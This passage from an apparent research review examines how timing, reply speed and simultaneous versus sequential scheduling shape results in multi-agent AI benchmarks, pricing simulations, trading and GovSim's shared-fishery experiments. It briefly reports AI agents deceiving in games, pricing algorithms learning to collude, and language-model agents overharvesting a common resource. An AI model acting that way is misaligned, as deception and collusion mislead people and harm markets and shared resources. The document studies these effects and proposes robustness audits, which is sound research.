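Timing and a limit on message length affected how influential an agent appeared. Claude Opus 5 was among the models most likely to take the initiative when judged by everything it wrote, but near the middle when judged by what the other agents received and when they received it.

Modifying a model can change its speed as well as its behavior. Casey and colleagues attached an adapter trained for honesty to a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. Deception fell to 6% of games, but the average reply took 18.2 seconds, and the agent made 5.2 calls per game instead of 7.8. Comparing the two versions in real time therefore also means comparing a slower agent with a faster one.

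### When thinking uses up game time

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) developed the kind of real-time setting that Four Bridges uses, in which the world changes while an agent reasons. Several newer benchmarks compare real-time games with versions that pause for each reply.

In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the same games with the game clock either paused or running while the models thought. In one game, two copies of a model cooperate to fill orders before a deadline. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the drop in scores with the clock running to the models taking fewer actions. Readers can check this against the reported figures by scaling each paused-clock score down in proportion to the actions lost.

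| Model | Actions, paused | Actions, charged | Score, paused | Score expected from fewer actions | Score, charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 14 | 0.368 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 33 | 0.152 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84 | 36 | 0.148 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 55 | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.024 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower mostly because they took fewer actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored only about half of what we would expect from the number of actions they still took, so outdated information or poor coordination probably hurt them as well. Each score is an average of only five games, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

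Delay can sometimes help an agent. In a game about surviving on a platform that gradually falls apart, where standing still is nearly the best strategy, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored higher when the game continued while they were thinking.

Lin and colleagues also had different models compete. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by ten games to none when thinking time didn't count, but by only five to three, with two draws, when it did. They attribute the narrower margin to both sides facing the same delay. However, GPT-5.5 took about 16 seconds per decision, while the other models took 4 to 7. Their explanation is therefore wrong if the program delayed each player by its own thinking time, whereas if it made both players wait equally, the match tested a shared delay.

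*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests unequal speed more clearly. Four agents play a shooting game, each running separately, so a slow model never holds up a fast one. The game advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds whether or not the agents have replied. In the cooperative version, all four agents use the same model, while in the competitive version, four different models play against each other.

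| Model | Median reply time | Cooperative: paused / 250 ms / 40 ms | Competitive: paused / 250 ms / 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 / 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.82 / 0.68 / 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 / 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.54 / 0.36 / 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.05 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.05 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.11 |

Cooperation suffered most. In competition, the stronger models lost part of their lead but stayed ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 50 times as long to reply as Gemma 4 E4B but still scored about five times as high at the shortest interval. Gemma's small gain doesn't show that it played better, because even the score of a policy that moved at random rose from 0.09 to 0.12 in a similar set of matches as its opponents got worse.

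The drop between 250 and 40 milliseconds may come mostly from idle time rather than outdated information, since replies take equally long in both cases. Each action appears to last for one interval, after which the agent does nothing until its next reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replies every 3.2 seconds, would therefore be active about 8% of the time at 250 milliseconds and 1% at 40. An agent that kept moving between replies might lose much less.

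Wang and colleagues also had one model control all four characters. This improved cooperation when the game paused, but replies took about 1.5 times as long, and the advantage disappeared at 40 milliseconds. A simple rule-based bot, which replied almost instantly, scored about 0.34 in the cooperative game in every mode, higher than any of the language models scored in real time.

Comparing one model at two settings avoids some of the differences that come with comparing separate models. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark based on *League of Legends*, reducing GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort cut its average reply time from 16.67 to 7.47 seconds and raised its replies per episode from 27.1 to 43.9. Faster feedback may have helped it complete more tasks, but lower effort also changes the reasoning itself. More replies don't help if the actions are ineffective. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash seldom ran out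 of time, but it reached the limit of 100 replies in 26 tasks at low effort and 29 at medium effort.

A ranking from paused games may therefore not hold in live ones. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) reports that the ranking of single agents changed substantially once reply time counted. On average, GPT-3.5 lost 0.12 of its score and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.41. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a model that took about 19 seconds per reply beat a faster one in five of six types of game when the games were paused. One remedy is to combine fast and slow models. Wen and colleagues ran quick reactions and slower planning at the same time, and this did better than either alone as the games became harder and faster.

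### Algorithms that set prices

Economists have studied timing in simulations where learning algorithms set prices for competing firms. In 2020, Calvano and co-authors simulated firms that used Q-learning and set their prices simultaneously. In 2021, Klein simulated two Q-learning firms that took turns setting prices. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), both studies found collusion, meaning that the algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

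This suggests that collusion does not require simultaneous moves, but the two studies differed in more than the schedule. Klein's algorithms responded to the rival's current price, while those in the simultaneous design used past prices of both firms, according to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021). The review also suggests that taking turns may be the better model of fast AI systems. It describes a case in which a fast-learning neural-network algorithm exploited a slower-learning Q-learning algorithm instead of colluding with it.

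Later researchers questioned how well the Q-learning results apply to real markets. The 2025 survey finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and reports that collusion disappeared when the algorithms experimented enough. However, *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites evidence by Assad and co-authors of algorithmic collusion in the German retail gasoline market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that neural-network algorithms reached collusion faster than Q-learning in some runs. Its algorithms set prices simultaneously, and it describes sequential pricing as a natural extension.

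*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) varies the timing of price updates in a market with two Q-learning firms. If the algorithms don't take the rival's price into account, asynchronous updating makes it harder for them to reach a high price together, so adding random variation to update times can reduce collusion. But if an algorithm can detect and respond to its rival's current price, collusion becomes more likely.

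Asker, Fershtman and Pakes use "asynchronous" in another sense, to describe how an algorithm learns. An asynchronous learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. A synchronous learner also works out what the other prices would have earned and updates all its estimates. Another paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), explains why asynchronous learners tend to collude. Such a learner has observed the high price's profits only when both firms charged it, so its estimate for that price stays favorable during a price war and eventually brings the firms back to high prices. This does not conflict with the finding that asynchronous updating can discourage collusion, because "asynchronous" has a different meaning there.

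None of these results concerns a firm that is always faster than its rival. Brown and MacKay studied firms that reprice at different frequencies. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites their 2023 paper for the finding that simple pricing rules can raise prices without explicit coordination.

Prices can rise when one firm reprices faster than another. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 1 − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they set prices simultaneously, neither can gain by changing its price once both charge 0.667. Now suppose one firm reprices weekly and the other hourly. The hourly firm can always choose its best response to the weekly firm's price, which is 0.5 + r/4. The weekly firm can anticipate that if it charges more, its rival will too, so its best price is about 0.714, and the hourly firm then charges 0.679. Both prices are higher than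 when the firms moved simultaneously, although the firms have no agreement and neither threatens to punish the other. The faster firm charges less than the slower one and earns more, 0.461 against 0.446.

### Races to be first

Most stock exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time in order of arrival, so being slightly faster can be worth a lot of money. When news changes the value of a share, the first trader to react can buy or sell at the old price before anyone corrects it, while a trader who arrives a millisecond later gets nothing. In a 2015 paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that this design causes a wasteful arms race in speed. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price.

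A batch auction is a deliberate use of synchronous updating. Suppose one trader needs 2 milliseconds to react to news and another needs 3. Under continuous trading, the first trader always wins. If a batch closes every 100 milliseconds and news arrives at a random moment, the first trader has an advantage only when the news comes between 2 and 3 milliseconds before a batch closes, which happens 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, both orders land in the same batch, and the traders have to compete on price.

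When language models act as customers, businesses can gain from responding quickly even if the exchange's rules don't favor speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI assistants choose among proposals from businesses. The business that responded first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than any other competitive factor in the study. Even GPT-4.1, whose choices were the most varied, picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors. The assistants seemed to accept the first adequate offer without comparing it with the rest, so a business could gain more by responding sooner than by improving its price or quality.

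As in a batch auction, a marketplace could hold all proposals until a deadline and then deliver them together. The assistant would still have to read them in some order, so the marketplace would also need to shuffle them.

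## How far do simulations support claims of collective harm among AI agents at different speeds?

A simulation run in equal rounds can show that AI agents are capable of causing a collective harm, but not how likely they are to cause it when some act faster than others. This limit matters because researchers already cite such simulations in warnings. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, warns that without further protections, groups of AI agents may "replicate or even accelerate the tragedy of the commons", the ruin of a shared resource by users who each take too much. Much of the evidence it cites for this warning comes from GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource.

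The reasoning from a simulation to a warning of this kind runs as follows:

1. In a simulation, a group of AI agents causes a collective harm.
2. The simulated agents, their incentives and their surroundings resemble those of a deployed system.
3. The simulation's schedule resembles the timing of the deployed system, or the harm would also occur under that timing.
4. The deployed agents therefore risk causing the harm.

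Authors seldom state the third step, which is that the simulation's timing matches the deployed system's. If it doesn't, the warning may be a false alarm because the simulation's rounds caused the harm. A developer who concludes that a deployed system is safe because a simulation showed no harm makes the same assumption, and may be falsely reassured.

### What GovSim tested

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the program carries out all the catches at once. The agents then learn what each of them caught and can discuss it. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios apply the same mathematics to a pasture and a polluted river.

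A run counts as a success if the resource lasts 12 months. GPT-4o, the best model, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%), with five runs in each scenario. With so few runs, its true rate could be from about 30% to 75%. Most of the other models never succeeded. Agents running on Llama-3-70B or Claude 3 Haiku ended with an average of 20 tons each, exactly a fifth of the original stock, so they had emptied the lake in the first month. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

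Later studies used different models but kept the same schedule. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the same private monthly harvest. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the relationships between agents in groups of three or five, and arranges the five-agent groups in chains, stars, trees and complete networks, but its agents still harvest simultaneously. All agents in a group run on the same model to prevent differences in capability from confounding the results, which also removes a likely source of differences in speed.

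These experiments can show how overfishing spreads from one month to the next, which is part of what Hammond and colleagues mean by acceleration. They separately predict that AI systems will interact much faster than people do. GovSim provides no evidence about the effects of that speed, because every agent harvests exactly once between regrowths.

### An illustration with five fishing agents

A small example illustrates how much can depend on this. It uses GovSim's regrowth rule with simple agents that catch 10 tons every time they act. It is not a result from GovSim.

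If all five agents act once a month, they catch 50 tons and leave 50, which double to 100, so the stock lasts indefinitely. Now suppose one agent acts twice a month.

| Month | Stock at the start | Catch | Stock after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 (all that is left) | 0 |

The agents catch the same amount per action as before, and the lake regrows by the same rule. The rounds had fixed how often each agent acted, although the description of the agents included no rates.

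If S is the stock at the start of a month and H is the total catch, the stock a month later is

min(100, 2(S − H)),

or zero if the agents catch everything. Small excesses therefore grow quickly. If one agent acts only 10% more often than the others, the total catch averages 51 tons. With a steady catch of 51, the stock goes 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 and runs out in the sixth month.

Faster agents can cause a collapse even when they all act at the same speed. If all five act twice a month, they catch the whole 100 tons in the first month. A round therefore fixes both the agents' speeds relative to each other and their speed relative to the resource.

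Irregular timing alone can also exhaust the stock. Suppose each agent acts once a month on average, but at random moments independent of the others. In any month there is a 38% chance of more than five harvests. Quiet months can't make up for busy ones when the lake is full, because it holds no more than 100 tons. The stock has about a 3% chance of lasting 12 months, even though all the agents act at the same average rate.

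The example is fragile by design, since 50 tons is the most that the group can take without reducing a full stock. If one agent acts k times a month and the other four act once, a full stock lasts as long as the catch per action is no more than

50/(4 + k) tons.

This limit is 8.3 tons for an agent that acts twice a month and 3.6 tons for one that acts ten times. The example also assumes that agents decide how much to catch per action. An agent that followed a monthly quota could act more often without catching more.

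### Agents that react

Agents that notice the stock falling might restrain themselves. Suppose the five agents discover the extra harvest and start dividing half of the current stock equally among the six harvests. The other half then doubles back to the same level, so the decline stops. If the agents react after one month, the stock settles at 80 tons. If they take two months, it settles at 40, and after three months the stock is gone. The outcome therefore depends on the delay before they react as well as on rate.

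A partial reaction may only postpone the collapse. If each harvest takes a tenth of the month's opening stock, six harvests take 60%, and after regrowth the stock is a fifth smaller each month. A 12-month simulation would count as a success because the stock would still be above GovSim's limit of 5 tons, but it would fall below that limit two months later.

GovSim's agents showed some restraint. Piatti and colleagues found that communication reduced overuse by 21%. They also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a cooperative norm, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit. The resource lasted in 5 of 15 runs with the newcomer and 8 of 15 without it. In one example, the newcomer made a large catch at first, then reduced its catch after discussion with the others.

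This is the closest GovSim comes to testing a fast agent, because one double-sized catch reduces the stock as much as two usual catches. But the other agents could object after each of the newcomer's catches, whereas a fast agent in a deployed system might harvest several more times before any other agent replied.

### How rounds can create a false alarm

In GovSim, agents must commit to a catch before they know what the others will take. Suppose five agents each want 20 tons but won't knowingly reduce the stock below 50. If they all decide at once when the lake holds its full 100 tons, they each take 20 and empty it. If they act one at a time and can see the current stock, the first two take 20 each, the third takes 10, and the last two take nothing. The stock then recovers fully, although the catch is very unequal.

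A simulation with simultaneous harvests would then exaggerate the danger from agents that can watch the stock. Friedman and Oprea's laboratory players also cooperated far more when they could respond quickly than when they had to wait for a round to end. But visibility can also encourage overuse. Hammond and colleagues, citing earlier work on social dilemmas, note that agents often respond to another's overuse by taking more themselves. If the last two agents saw the lake emptying and rushed to take what was left, acting in turn would not protect the stock.

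Even a schedule that updates agents one at a time can be unrealistic if it gives them no time to deliberate. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, study software agents that repeat a cycle of sensing, deliberating and acting. They want developers to run the same agent program in simulation as in deployment, and they examine different ways of fitting the cycle into simulated time. In a simulation of a drone team, they show that the choice between these ways can produce misleading results, and that a more faithful one can help developers find problems they would otherwise miss.

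For example, if a program treats a fishing agent's whole cycle as a single event, no other agent can fish between its look at the lake and its catch. An agent that sees 60 tons can then safely take 10. If sensing and acting are separate events, two agents may both see 60 tons and both take 10, leaving 40. Language-model agents are especially prone to this problem because they take seconds to reply, so a simulation that omits this delay would understate the risk.

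### Should such simulations carry scientific claims?

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a claim should be no stronger than the checks that support it. In a robustness audit, as they use the term, researchers change a simulation's design choices and record whether the result still holds.

Their main evidence is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between language-model agents that were given the same personality in different formats. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have missed the effect.

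They also tested one aspect of timing by varying the probability that an agent in a simulated social network of 100 agents is active in a given round. Varying this probability, which resembles the synchrony rate α, had no significant effect on either measure of polarization. The result is reassuring only for similar models, because these agents could not change their opinions. In other models, much of the sensitivity to schedules comes from agents changing in response to each other's changes.

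Ye and colleagues require more thorough audits for stronger claims. They distinguish exploratory claims, which suggest that something might happen, from claims about mechanisms and claims about policy. For the fishing agents, "the stock can collapse" would be an exploratory claim. "The stock collapses because agents can't see each other's catches" is a claim about a mechanism. "Limiting every agent to one catch a day would prevent collapse" is a claim about policy and needs the most thorough audit. Even an exploratory claim should rest on more than one prompt, random seed or model.

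The opposing view is that these simulations are useful without being accurate copies of anything. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, consider them best suited to finding collective patterns and generating hypotheses. They point to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which showed one way neighborhoods can become segregated, even though it didn't reproduce any actual city. But they caution that language models tend to behave like an average person, so where the agents vary less than real people do, researchers should claim only qualitative patterns.

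Both papers are about simulations of people. When the simulated agents stand for AI agents, researchers can use the same model that a company will deploy. The lack of variety among the agents may even be realistic, since Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a few similar models. These similarities reduce the doubt about whether the agents behave realistically, but not about whether their timing is realistic.

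The two positions are compatible if the claim is only that a harm is possible. To show this, a researcher needs just one schedule under which the harm occurs, provided that a deployed system could use that schedule. GovSim meets this condition for systems that collect every agent's request and process them together. One schedule is not enough to establish how often collapse occurs, because the frequency may change with the schedule.

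Simulations might also rank safeguards correctly even if they get the frequency of harm wrong. If a change of schedule raises the risk by a similar amount under every safeguard, the best one remains the best. But timing can reverse a ranking. Suppose one rule limits each catch to 8 tons and another limits each agent to 10 tons a month. In equal rounds, agents that catch as much as they can take 40 tons under the first rule and 50 under the second, so the limit per catch leaves more stock and ranks higher. If one agent acts four times a month, the limit per catch allows 64 tons. The stock then falls from 100 tons to 72, then to 16, and runs out in the third month, while the monthly limit still holds the catch to 50 tons.

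### A test for timing

A researcher can find out how much a claimed harm depends on timing by changing one part of the schedule at a time. The table shows one way to do this.

| What to vary | What to keep the same | Settings to try |
|---|---|---|
| Order | number of actions per agent, age of information | several fixed orders, an order reshuffled every round |
| Rate | total number of actions, age of information | one agent acting 2, 5 or 10 times as often as each of the others |
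| Delay | number and order of actions | older information for everyone, then for one agent only |
| Synchrony rate α | total number of actions | values from 1 down to about one agent per step |

Researchers can separate the effect of unequal speed from the effect of more activity by keeping the total number of actions the same. In the fishing example, the sixth harvest caused the collapse. If the fast agent acted ten times in six months and each of the others five times, with exactly five harvests every month, the stock would last despite the unequal speeds. But a deployed agent that speeds up will usually add actions, so researchers should also run a version where the total rises. The difference between the two versions shows how much of the harm comes from extra activity.

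A switch from simultaneous to one-at-a-time decisions needs a similar control. The agents can act in turn but use information from the start of the round, much as agents acted in turn on outdated information in Huberman and Glance's test with old scores.

The results for each fixed order are worth reporting because averages over many random orders can hide large effects, as the chain of loan decisions showed. The sweep over α also needs intermediate values, because Grilo and Correia found settings where cooperation was almost the same at both ends of the range but much lower in the middle.

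The next step is to replace invented schedules with measured ones. Researchers can log how long the deployed agents take to reply and use those times in an event-driven simulation. A busy server can slow many agents at once, so replaying whole stretches of the log is better than drawing each reply time separately, which would miss these shared delays. Recorded times also include the occasional very slow reply, which a median would hide.

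Each schedule needs enough runs with different random seeds. If the stock survives all five runs, the true chance of collapse could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty runs without a collapse lower that limit to about 10%.

Researchers should report the range of results over all the schedules that fit the deployed system. If the stock collapses in 60% to 70% of runs under every such schedule, the warning does not depend on the details of timing. If the range is 5% to 70%, an average would be misleading, and the claim needs a condition, such as "when one agent acts at least twice as often as the others".

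Such a test would fit into a procedure offered by Ye and colleagues. Their list of design choices to vary includes turn order and whether turns are fixed or free, but doesn't list response times separately. A researcher states the claim, decides in advance which changes to make and what would count as preserving the claim, and then classifies the result as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. The classification depends on what the claim is about. If a harm appears only when one agent is faster, a claim about agents at different speeds is limited in scope, while a claim about greed is sensitive to implementation if the researcher chose rounds only for convenience. This is close to the distinction between a finding about timing and an artifact.

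### What the test would cost

Sweeps that take minutes with rule-based agents are expensive with language models. A 12-month GovSim run with five agents needs at least 60 model calls for the harvest decisions, before any discussion. Testing 15 schedules with 30 runs each would therefore take at least 27,000 calls for one model and 108,000 for four. Testing every combination of four orders, four rates, four delays and six values of α would mean 384 schedules, or about 690,000 calls per model at 30 runs each.

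Even tens of thousands of language-model calls may be too few to detect an effect of timing. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 language-model agents try to agree on a name, and used about 32,000 calls to run eight versions 20 times each. The baseline drew two agents at random, while one version paired off the whole population, which changed how often agents act. In the baseline, 35% of runs settled on a particular name, compared with 55% under full pairing, but with only 20 runs each the difference could easily be chance. A researcher needs about 93 runs under each schedule to have a good chance of telling a 50% risk of collapse from a 30% risk.

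Ye and colleagues answer the objection about cost by matching the audit to the claim and first testing the design choices most likely to affect it. For a warning about fast agents, researchers would test rate and delay before the wording of the agents' names. They can also use rule-based agents to find schedules near which the outcome changes, then run language-model agents on schedules close to those. The language-model agents may change their behavior at different schedules, so the runs should cover a wide margin on both sides.

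Hammond and colleagues suggest another way to save resources, which is to fine-tune smaller models to stand in for larger ones in a restricted setting. Smaller models often reply faster, so a timing test would have to make them reply at the speed of the models they replace.

### What authors have to report

Readers can't do any of this unless they can tell how a published simulation scheduled its agents. The most widely used standard for describing agent-based models is ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which Volker Grimm and co-authors introduced in 2006. It has seven elements, one of which covers the model's processes and their scheduling. One criticism of ODD is that it relies on prose, which leaves room for different readings. An author following ODD could write "each month, the agents harvest" without making clear whether they harvest at the same time.

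VISA, a standard by He, makes this harder to leave out. Its schedule table lists every step of the simulation, which agents carry it out, and one of four modes: synchronous, sequential in a fixed order, random order, or asynchronous. Details go in brackets, such as the sorting rule for an order ("by wealth, descending") or the average rate for agents that act at random times. A separate table lists which information each agent can read. VISA records order and rate directly but has no column for the age of the information.

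ODD+LLM extends ODD to language-model agents and covers timing in two items. The first is the schedule the author intended, including the length of a time step, who acts when, and in what order. The second is what the program does when it runs, including whether it sends its calls one after another or at the same time, and whether the order within a step is always the same. The two can differ, for example when an author intends simultaneous decisions but the program applies each reply as it arrives.

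Published papers describe the intended schedule much better than its execution. Downes and colleagues scored each item in 28 papers from 0 to 2, based on how completely a reader could reconstruct it. The two items on scheduling and on how one step feeds into the next averaged 1.73, while the two on the order of calls and on randomness introduced by the model's provider averaged 0.90. GovSim, one of the 28 papers, left 20 choices open by their count. Only one person did the scoring, so these figures are rough.

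ODD+LLM does not call for authors to report reply times or test another schedule. Authors could supply much of the missing information by publishing a log of when each agent read its information, when its reply arrived and when its action took effect. Readers could then work out the order, rate and delay.
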